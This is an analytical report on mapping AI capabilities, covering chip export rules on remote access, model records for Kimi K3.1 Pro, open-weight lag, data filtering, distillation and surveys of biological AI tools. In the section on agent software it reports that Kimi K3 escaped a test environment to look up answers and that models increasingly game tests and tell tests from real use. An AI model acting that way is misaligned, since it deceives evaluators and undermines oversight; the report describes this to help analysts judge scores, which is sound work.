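BIS released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from Macau and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, and foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in any of these places.

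BIS measures the limit in "total processing performance", which combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The limit is 12 million, added up across all the chips that such companies can use at one data centre or a linked group. National Law Review calculates that reaching it takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 223 of its newer B300s. A data centre that rents out 500 H100s would stay under the limit, but replacing them with 500 B300s would bring the total to more than twice the limit.

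The rule covers how a chip is used after it is sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the data centre takes on a Chinese customer. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. If an operator won't say who its customers are, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. These requirements should produce records of who uses the chips, which have been the hardest data for analysts to get.

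Electricity use could not have filled that gap. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At the worldwide average of about 670 watts per H100-equivalent, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 15,000 of them, roughly 20 times the new limit. Analysts can use power consumption to help find large sites, but not to identify their tenants.

BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

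The rule had an effect within days. Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to rent B300 chips in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). It had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, when 15 per cent is typical, which suggests it wanted the chips badly.

The rule's overall effect on Chinese developers is uncertain. Its text does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks the next video for a user. This exemption could be large, because the operator of the two biggest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. BIS will have to check whether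 the chips are used only to recommend videos.

The legal basis is also doubtful. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The bill has not become law.

ChinaTalk's model suggests that for every 10 per cent of China's rented computing power that the rule stops, China would, by the end of 2028, be a little over a month later in reaching a given level of computing power for advanced training. If the rule stopped half, the delay would be a little over five months. The model's largest unknown is how much the rule will stop, which depends on licences, exemptions and evasion.

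### Training models and running them

Training a leading model uses thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Few organisations can assemble that many, and the data centres that house them are large enough for outsiders to find and study. For instance, Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chips and data centres are probably the most informative layer of the AI stack for judging which states or companies could train a leading model within two years.

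Even then, computing power is an imperfect guide to how good the model will be. ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability between American and Chinese models to be narrower than the gap in compute. A developer that is behind can copy published methods, train on a stronger model's answers or steal the model outright.

The same layer is a much weaker guide to who can run an existing model. A server with eight H100s can run many open-weight models, yet it has about 1 per cent of the computing power at which the new US rule applies and is too small to show up in any national estimate. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues similarly that most states can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without training a leading model themselves.

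Chips become a constraint again when an actor wants to run a model on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot looked for at least 8,000 chips in Europe, mainly to serve users, though it also asked about training. A state that wanted to run a million AI agents at once would also need a great many chips. An analyst assessing misuse should therefore estimate how many copies of a model the actor needs, and for how long. A small group that needs one copy for a month could rent a single server.

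## Mapping general-purpose AI models and agents

Two groups with identical servers can have very different capabilities if one runs a better model. Analysts therefore keep a record for each general-purpose model that matters to their question. The record should cover the developer, the relevant abilities, the form of access, the safeguards, the running cost, the hardware needed, and the software that turns the model into an agent.

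### The model record

The record below describes Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro for an assessment of hacking threats. It draws on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and, for the hardware, Willison's *27th July 2026*. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

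| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Moonshot, Beijing |
| Version | Kimi K3 with much more post-training (refinement after the initial training) |
| Relevant ability | 81% on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws |
| Access | Moonshot's own service from 23 October 2026; downloadable weights from 4 November |
| Safeguards | Moonshot removed cyberattack material from training, and can restrict and monitor use on its own service |
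| Cost | $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, on Moonshot's service |
| Hardware | About 1.56 terabytes of memory, judging by Kimi K3 |
| Agent software | Moonshot's Kimi Code, or another compatible program |

The hardware requirement rules out some users. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so a group would need at least three such servers just to load a model of this size. A group with only one server would probably have to choose a smaller model.

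Cost per task is a better guide than price per token because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same work. Kimi K3.1 Pro used 150 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, at about an eighth of the cost. An actor who needs thousands of attempts might well prefer the cheaper model.

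A language model on its own only produces text. Agent software gives the model a goal, carries out the commands it writes, such as running a program or opening a web page, and returns the results to it until the task ends. The choice of software can change a model's test score, so the record should name the software and list the tools it provides. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's technical description, reports that Moonshot ran one coding test with Kimi Code, while the test's official leaderboard lists K3 at 67.3 with a different program.

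Agents can also cheat on tests. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and looked for the answers online. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often exploit loopholes in tests and distinguish tests from real use. A score can therefore be too high or too low, so analysts should check how the testers obtained it.

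### Why a model's name is not enough

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and the same model can perform very differently at different settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort but 35 at low effort, one point below Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. Maximum effort costs about ten times as much per task as low effort, so a group with little money may have to use the weaker setting.

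Databases can hide this difference. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6 at several settings, from no extended reasoning to maximum effort, but gives them all the same score on its Capabilities Index, evidently because it calculates one score per model.

Versions of a model with the same name can also have different safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, the two government bodies compared it with closed US models whose safeguards they had switched off, although the public versions have them on. This is a fair way to compare ability, but it overstates what an ordinary customer could get from the US models.

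Finally, a model can reappear under another name. Cursor, an American coding start-up, used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, according to Fortune (2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that by the end of 2025 developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. An analyst who searches only for "Kimi" or "Qwen" could miss many of these.

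The useful unit of analysis is therefore a specific model version with a stated effort setting, safeguards, agent software and form of access.

### Forms of access

| Form of access | Example | What outsiders can observe | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's service | Claude Opus 5.5 | Answers, prices and test scores, but not the weights or other customers' use | Yes |
| Restricted access | OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | Mostly what the developer and approved customers report | Yes |
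| Downloadable weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | The weights and the model's behaviour in any test, but often not its training data or who runs it | Not from people who have copies |
| Internal only | Moonshot's unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro | Only what the developer discloses or insiders leak | Outsiders have no access to withdraw |

A company that runs a model as a service can close accounts and improve its safeguards at any time, but it can also run out of computing capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

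Under restricted access, the developer also vets the customer. OpenAI, for example, offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Analysts can record that result, but they need OpenAI's approval to run their own tests.

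Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host it, and licences add little protection against misuse. Willison notes that the main special condition in the licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model, was that very large businesses display the model's name. Download counts give some idea of a model's spread, but not of who downloaded it or why. CAISI found that in its first month Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had in the same period.

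Internal models are the hardest to map. Epoch AI's database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "unreleased", with no overall score. Outsiders know of Moonshot's unfiltered model only because the company published a result for it.

The form of access can change, so the record should include dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot for its first 12 days. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" described only an intention during that time.

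### Estimating the open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. It helps analysts estimate when a capability that a company can still withdraw will become impossible for anyone to withdraw.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The lag is counted from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. Counting to the announcement on 23 October would give 52 days, but nobody outside Moonshot could run the model independently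 then.

By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so a figure taken just after a major release will look unusually small. Raschka finds that several leading open-weight models were about two to six months behind at launch. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

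For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that a downloadable model will match the general abilities of today's best public model within about six months. The lag behind the best model in existence is probably longer, because Raschka's method excludes unreleased models.

### Why the lag differs by task

A model that is close to the leaders overall can still be far behind on the task that matters. In July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested that the overall gap with the leaders had shrunk to perhaps three to five months. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, it never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its own choosing. TechInformed reports that the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

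Artificial Analysis's results from October show how much the gap varies:

| Test | Type of work | Leading model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding through a command line | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | Research-level physics | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% |
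| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a computer | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% |

Results differ even between the two coding tests. An open-weight model leads one, but on the other the best open-weight model trails the leader by 18 points.

An overall index averages these gaps, so the result depends on how much weight each test gets. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 0.7 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Moonshot, and 25 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. In an index of only these two tests, the overall gap would be about 6 points if Terminal-Bench 4.0 counted for 80 per cent (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 25), and about 20 points if Terminal-Bench-Science did.

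This happened when Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 46, and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12, although the models had not become worse. The 12-point figure counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight before its weights were public. Among models that people could already download, the gap was 26 points.

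Public tests tend to make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that they lagged by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Very easy tests also hide gaps, because every strong model scores near the top. In CAISI's older evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model scored within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test, but on a set of hacking challenges it scored 40 per cent and GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent.

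An analyst should therefore measure the lag on tests close to the harm in question, preferably private and difficult ones, and use the overall index only as a check.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro shows about filtering

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download it can modify it. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that Moonshot instead tried to limit what Kimi K3.1 Pro learned. Moonshot removed cyberattack material, including practice tasks, from the later stages of training but kept general coding. To measure the effect, it also trained a similar version without these cuts.

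| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered and released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the failure rate, with the released model failing 19 per cent of the tasks. But the released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the unfiltered model had gained over K3, or about five-sixths. Most of the improvement evidently did not depend on the material that Moonshot removed. Exploiting a flaw requires a model to read code, find errors and persist with a long task, and these skills also make it useful to programmers.

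The experiment probably understates how effective filtering could be. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had. A developer who filtered the data from the start of training might remove more of this knowledge, though general coding skill would still transfer to hacking.

The effect on an attacker also depends on which other models are available. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was already downloadable, so by this measure the filtered Kimi offered no uplift to someone who could run either model. The unfiltered version would have offered 4.8 points. This result fits Moonshot's stated aim, which The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes as avoiding an open release that would push the frontier of hacking ability further. A developer can meet that aim and still release a model that is very good at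 hacking, because other developers keep advancing the frontier.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. This takes less computing power than training a model from scratch, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that the student usually remains weaker than the teacher unless its developer improves it further.

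A hardware map would show the chips that trained the student model but not the student's dependence on the teacher, which another company may have trained on far more chips in another country. Analysts can record this dependence as a link between the two models. Such links run in both directions between the United States and China. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its Inkling model.

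The Commission reports that the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission, using fraudulent accounts and intermediaries to collect answers on a large scale. In the Commission's view, this lets the developers bypass safeguards and in effect get round US export controls on advanced chips. Distillation is a common technique that dates back to a 2006 paper, so evidence that a developer used it does not prove misconduct.

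It is unclear how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi judged K3 "somewhat distilled" and probably weaker in practice than on benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results on difficult exploits. This is plausible because a student model learns little from questions its teacher model refuses to answer. However, Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to a large increase in its own post-training, and its president told the World Economic Forum that a shortage of computing power had forced the company to focus on research and efficiency.

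If distillation is the main reason Chinese models are close behind, the lag should lengthen when American companies block the accounts used for it or keep their best models internal, because Chinese developers would lose the model outputs they train on. If the developers' own research matters more, the lag should change much less.

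## Surveying AI tools built for biology

An analyst who lists only general-purpose models will miss biological AI tools, which the Frontier Model Forum credits with much of the recent progress in biotechnology. Two surveys, the Global Risk Index and an Epoch AI database, each counted more than a thousand of these tools, but the percentages they report are easy to misread.

### What the tools take in and produce

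A protein is a chain of units called amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each unit. They also write DNA as a string, using four letters. Biological AI tools learn patterns in these strings, in the shapes of molecules or in measurements of what molecules do.

A structure prediction tool predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Researchers use the shape to work out how the protein functions and where a drug might attach to it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, gives AlphaFold 3 as a leading example. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins interact with other molecules.

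A protein design tool takes a description of a shape or function, such as breaking down grease in cold water, and proposes protein sequences that might have it. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the American engineering biology consortium EBRC, notes that these tools can design molecules that don't exist in nature. Such molecules could become new materials or medicines but could also harm people, animals or plants. Many designs fail in the laboratory, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the tools still speed up research because testing computer-generated designs is much faster than devising them by hand.

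Genome models take DNA sequences as input. Some identify the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off, which could help a plant breeder find out why one variety of wheat survives drought. Others, such as the Arc Institute's Evo 2, learn general patterns that researchers can apply to many tasks.

The types of tool overlap. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict protein structures, but Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes how researchers later adapted it to predict whether changing a single amino acid would disrupt a human protein. A tool's label mainly reflects its developers' intended use, so an analyst should also record the uses others have adapted it for.

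Many AI tools for biology use the same kind of neural network as chatbots, but they are usually much smaller. Epoch AI finds that most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model with three billion parameters needs about 6 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming computer has. The language model Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 260 times as much. Universities publish most of the biology tools, whereas large companies build the leading language models.

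Safeguards are also harder to apply to these tools. A chatbot can refuse a request whose wording reveals a harmful purpose, but a person can give a design tool a sequence or a target shape without stating a purpose. Zakaria (2026) argues in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that safety rules written for language models fit these tools badly because those rules rely on refusals and content filters.

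*Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns that while chatbots might provide uplift to newcomers, some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. Most of that uplift would go to experts, although AI agents that operate the tools may extend it to people with less training.

### How the Global Risk Index rates tools

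The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. They wanted a repeatable way to find the tools that most need closer study. Zakaria, who co-wrote the Index, describes the process, which began with eight categories. The harmless uses in the table are examples.

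| Category | A harmless use |
|---|---|
| Protein engineering | Designing an enzyme for cold-water detergent |
| Small biomolecule design | Proposing a drug that binds to a given protein |
| Viral vector design | Improving the modified viruses that carry gene therapies into cells |
| Genetic modification and genome design | Choosing where to edit a crop's DNA |
| Pathogen property prediction | Predicting which antibiotics an infection will resist |
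| Host–pathogen interaction prediction | Finding human proteins that an antiviral drug could protect |
| Immune system modelling and vaccine design | Choosing which part of a virus to put in a vaccine |
| Experimental design, simulation and automation | Planning the next round of laboratory tests |

The researchers then looked for tools in each category. A literature search found 890, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. An analyst who relied on the literature search alone would have missed more than a fifth of these. The total probably still leaves out tools that drug companies keep private.

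From the 1,131 tools, the researchers shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier of their field. They then selected 57 of these to assess in detail, as a "minimal set" chosen to cover a range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities. The set is therefore neither a random sample nor a list of the most dangerous tools. Most of the 57 had appeared within the previous 18 months.

The researchers assessed each of the 57 tools for misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability, and combined the results into one score. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes a continuously updated successor to this assessment, reports that 13 tools were rated Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action. Some of the Red tools can predict how a virus might change to escape immunity,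 which also helps vaccine designers.

Neither Zakaria nor RAND gives the formula for the combined score, and the weights could change which tools rank highest. Suppose a panel scores two tools from 1 to 5. Tool A gets 5 for capability but 1 for availability, because its developer must approve each user. Tool B gets 3 for capability and 5 for availability. If both criteria count equally, A averages 3 and B averages 4, so B is the greater concern. If capability counts for 80 per cent, A is the greater concern, with a score of 4.2 against 3.4 for B.

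Including availability makes sense because a tool that nobody can obtain gives nobody any uplift. But it means a tool's rating can rise when its developer publishes the weights, even though the tool itself has not improved. Chan and colleagues also let context affect their risk tiers. They put protein design in a moderate tier but treat it as a leading concern if the user can also order synthetic DNA.

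The Index is best understood as a way to sort tools for further testing. Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper assessments of the priority tools, in which testers would also try to make them do harmful things. Evidence from such testing was scarce when the researchers did their work. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found a distinct lack of empirical studies of the risks from biological tools.

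Outsiders can't easily check the ratings either, because the Index does not name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend hackathon, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) take this to be a deliberate precaution. That seems right, since a public list of Red tools would also help people looking for tools to misuse.

### What the Index's percentages mean

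The figure that other publications most often repeat is that 23 per cent of leading biological tools have high misuse potential. The share depends entirely on which group of tools the analyst divides by:

| Group | Number of tools | Known Red tools as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed in detail | 57 | 22.8% |
| Shortlisted | 367 | 3.5% |
| Found in the search | 1,131 | 1.1% |

All three percentages are correct, but the lower two are minimums. The researchers didn't rate the 310 tools that made the shortlist but not the final set, and some of those might well be Red. If they were Red at half the rate of the assessed tools, there would be about 35 more, for a total of 48, or about 4 per cent of all the tools found. The researchers also didn't rate the tools that missed the shortlist, though these are probably less worrying.

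The probability of an attack depends on actors, laboratory work and defences as well as tools, so none of these figures measures it. The number of Red tools can also mislead as a measure of opportunity. If ten of them do much the same thing, an attacker with all ten can do little more than an attacker with one, and restricting a single tool does little to prevent misuse because the others can replace it.

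The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 61.5 per cent of the Red tools, or 8 of 13, were fully open source. The decimal place suggests too much precision for so few tools, since the figure would have been 54 per cent if one of the eight had been closed. Availability also counts towards the rating, so one would expect Red tools to be unusually open, and the figure does not show that developers are more careless with dangerous tools than with harmless ones. Still, at least eight tools of high concern have already been released and can no longer be recalled.

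### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI built a larger and more automated survey with funding from Sentinel Bio, which had also paid for Epoch's earlier work on biological models. The survey's database contains 1,196 models released since about September 2024, with citation counts from February 2026.

The researchers started with about 34,000 papers from three academic search services. They used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract as a "yes", "no" or "maybe" for describing a relevant new tool. They kept the "maybes" because missing a relevant paper would be worse than checking an irrelevant one. They then used one language model to screen the full texts and another to extract details such as each tool's purpose, size, training data and safeguards. They left out 165 papers that they could get only by buying them individually.

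People reviewed only 72 of the models in full. Epoch AI calls these "notable", usually because they come from a prominent group, have a heavily cited paper or appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. The label reflects attention rather than danger, so an obscure tool with a worrying ability could easily be among the other 1,124.

The totals of 1,131 and 1,196 count different things, so the difference of 65 does not measure how much the field grew. Epoch AI adapted the Index's categories, but it also included leading chatbots and AI research agents and left out most models from before September 2024.

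Both surveys also record where tools come from. Zakaria emphasises that developers in 76 countries built the Index's 1,131 tools, while Epoch AI finds that the United States and China are responsible for most models. These findings can both be true because most of the countries contribute only a few tools each. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most new tools but would still leave many outside it.

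#### Access

Epoch AI finds that 58 per cent of the models have public code for running them, 46 per cent have public training data and 23 per cent have downloadable weights. Only 3.8 per cent are available solely through a programming interface, which lets the developer monitor how people use them.

The figure for weights is surprisingly low, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most biological tools are open-weight. This may be partly because Epoch AI's language model could record a tool as open-weight only if it found a supporting sentence in the paper. The database could therefore omit weights that developers released later or mentioned only on a website. It also includes many minor academic models whose developers may never have prepared the weights for others to use.

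Closed weights offer less protection for biological AI tools than for a large chatbot. If a small tool's code and training data are public, another laboratory may be able to train its own copy on modest hardware.

#### Safeguards

Epoch AI counts a model as having a safeguard only if its developers took a concrete step to reduce misuse, such as removing dangerous data or restricting access. A statement that the benefits outweigh the risks does not qualify. By this standard, 3.2 per cent of the models have a safeguard.

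That average combines two very different groups. Among leading language models, 95 per cent have safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models. These percentages are consistent with 21 of 22 language models and 17 of the other 1,174 models. The share is higher than average among notable models, at 35 per cent (25 of 72), but most of those 25 are also language models. If all 22 language models are in the notable group, only 4 of the other 50 notable models have any safeguard.

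Language model developers mostly safeguard their models by filtering requests and answers or restricting access. Developers of biological tools more often adjust the model after training or remove dangerous sequences from the training data, as Evo 2's developers did with certain viruses. Epoch AI did not test whether any of these safeguards work, and it warns that people who download a model can sometimes restore a missing ability with further training.

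The 3.2 per cent may be slightly too low. Researchers checked by hand every model that appeared to have a safeguard, which would remove false reports. They didn't check every model that appeared to have none, so a safeguard that the software failed to detect would usually go uncounted.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes an earlier finding that only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools had safeguards. The figure comes from a 2025 article by Villalobos and Atanasov, who found safeguards in fewer than 3 per cent of the more than 360 models then in Epoch AI's dataset. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives the total as 368 in June 2025. The dataset changed daily, which probably explains the difference between 368 and 375.

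Comparing the old 3 per cent with the new 3.2 per cent cannot show whether safeguards have become more common, because the two datasets cover different kinds of models. The older dataset concentrated on historically important models and significant ones from 2023 and 2024, and included only models that developers had explicitly trained on biological data. The newer one covers later releases and far more minor models, and over half its safeguards come from general-purpose language models. Comparing the old 3 per cent with the new 1.4 per cent for biological tools alone would make safeguards look rarer than before, when the main change may be that Epoch AI counted more obscure tools. To measure a trend, an analyst would have to apply one definition to similar tools from different years.

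#### Shared foundation models

Developers made 253 of the 1,196 models by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further for a narrower task. This saves effort because the existing model, called the base model, has already learned general patterns. The most popular base model is ESM-2, which Meta trained on millions of protein sequences. Developers used it for 58 of the 253 models and used ProtBERT, the next most popular, for 15.

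ESM-2 is not a chokepoint, because Meta cannot take back the copies that people have downloaded. Base models matter more for their influence on future tools. A much better base model could improve dozens of specialised tools within months. A developer who removed dangerous data before releasing a base model would affect every tool that others built on that model, at least until somebody trained the ability back in. Analysts should therefore record each tool's base model and watch for new base models.

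They should also search more than one category. Epoch AI lists ESM3, a successor to ESM-2, under "general-purpose" rather than "protein engineering". Manlangit and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to study protein engineering and found that this classification left some of the most influential protein models out of their count.

### Training compute as a warning sign

With more than a thousand tools to watch, governments would like a simple measure for identifying the few that need attention. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used training compute as the measure. Developers had to report on their security and safety testing if they trained any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number that appears in China's draft export list. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. President Trump revoked the order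 in January 2025, but compute thresholds are still worth assessing because any future rule could use them.

For many models, analysts can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of data processed in training

In early 2024, Epoch AI knew of one biological model above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters and processed a trillion units of protein data, so the formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ operations, six times the threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

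The case for a compute threshold is mainly practical. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. A high threshold also spares most university laboratories any paperwork. Size does improve ability to some extent, as xTrimoPGLM-100B did better than smaller protein models on most tests. GovAI explains that policymakers adopted compute thresholds for chatbots because compute strongly predicts what a chatbot can do, but considers it an open question how well compute predicts what biological tools can do.

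Epoch AI concluded in 2026 that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on the quantity and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities most relevant to misuse. A small model trained on the right data could be more worrying than a huge one trained on proteins in general.

Small models can also fall far below the threshold. DNABERT, a harmless model that finds control regions in DNA, took about 25 days to train on eight Nvidia gaming graphics cards. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the 10²³ threshold. At the speed Epoch AI assumes, the same eight cards would have needed about 49 years to reach the threshold.

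Fine-tuning also complicates compute thresholds. If a rule counts only the compute used for fine-tuning, a specialised tool built on a powerful base model will almost never reach the threshold. If the rule also counts the compute used to train the base model, every minor adaptation of xTrimoPGLM-100B would exceed it.

The word "primarily" left a gap for large models trained mostly on text. Meta trained Galactica-120B partly on protein and gene databases, using more than 10²³ operations, but most of the training data was text, so the model probably fell outside the biological rule. Epoch AI calculated that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could include all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences then in public databases and still be trained mostly on text. Its developer would not have to report it, even though its training compute would be 100 times the biological threshold.

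Outside analysts also lack reliable compute figures, because most developers don't publish them. Epoch AI's 2025 dataset has estimates for only 147 of its 368 models, and some are very rough. When Epoch AI rates an estimate "likely", the true value could be ten times higher or lower, so a model recorded at 5 × 10²² might be anywhere from a twentieth of the threshold to five times the threshold. A legal duty to report compute would largely solve this problem where developers are honest, because they know how much they used.

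It is also unclear whether many more models will exceed the limit. In early 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. At that rate, most of the dozen or so models near the limit would have exceeded it within about a year. Villalobos and Atanasov later found that the fast growth had come mainly between 2017 and 2021 and then slowed. The largest biological training runs Epoch AI knows of used around 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth of the number used for leading chatbots.

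*From Turing to Tomorrow* describes an alternative to compute thresholds: identifying the tools with the greatest potential for harm, assessing them and, where necessary, limiting access to qualified researchers. This addresses the danger more directly but takes far more work. The Index assessed only 57 of its 1,131 tools in detail, while applying a compute threshold requires one number per model.

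Compute is therefore most useful as an early sign of large new base models, which few organisations can afford to train but many others may build on. For small specialised tools, an analyst will learn more from what the tool does, which data and base model it uses, and who can download it.

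## Mapping the data that models learn from

Two models with the same design and training compute can have different abilities because they learned from different data. A map that covered only chips and model designs would miss this difference. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of data in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using the design of ESM-2, a popular base model for proteins. They trained models matched in size, training steps and amount of data, but excluded viral proteins from the training data for some of them. Among the largest models, those trained without viral data were clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and about as good as the others on non-viral proteins.

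Data matter so much in biology because scientists do not know most of its underlying rules. A chess program can improve without new data because the rules of chess are fully known. The National Academies point out that biological models have no such rules to train on, so they have to find patterns in large datasets.

### The data inventory

A data inventory lists the datasets relevant to the assessment's question and describes each one in the same way. The example below describes the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of measured protein structures that made AlphaFold possible. The entries for quality and size come from *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies' report.

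| Field | Question | Protein Data Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What do the data describe? | Proteins |
| Labels | What has someone measured about each item? | The protein's three-dimensional shape |
| Quality | Are the measurements reliable and consistent? | Unusually high, in a standard format |
| Size | How many labelled items are there? | About 200,000 |
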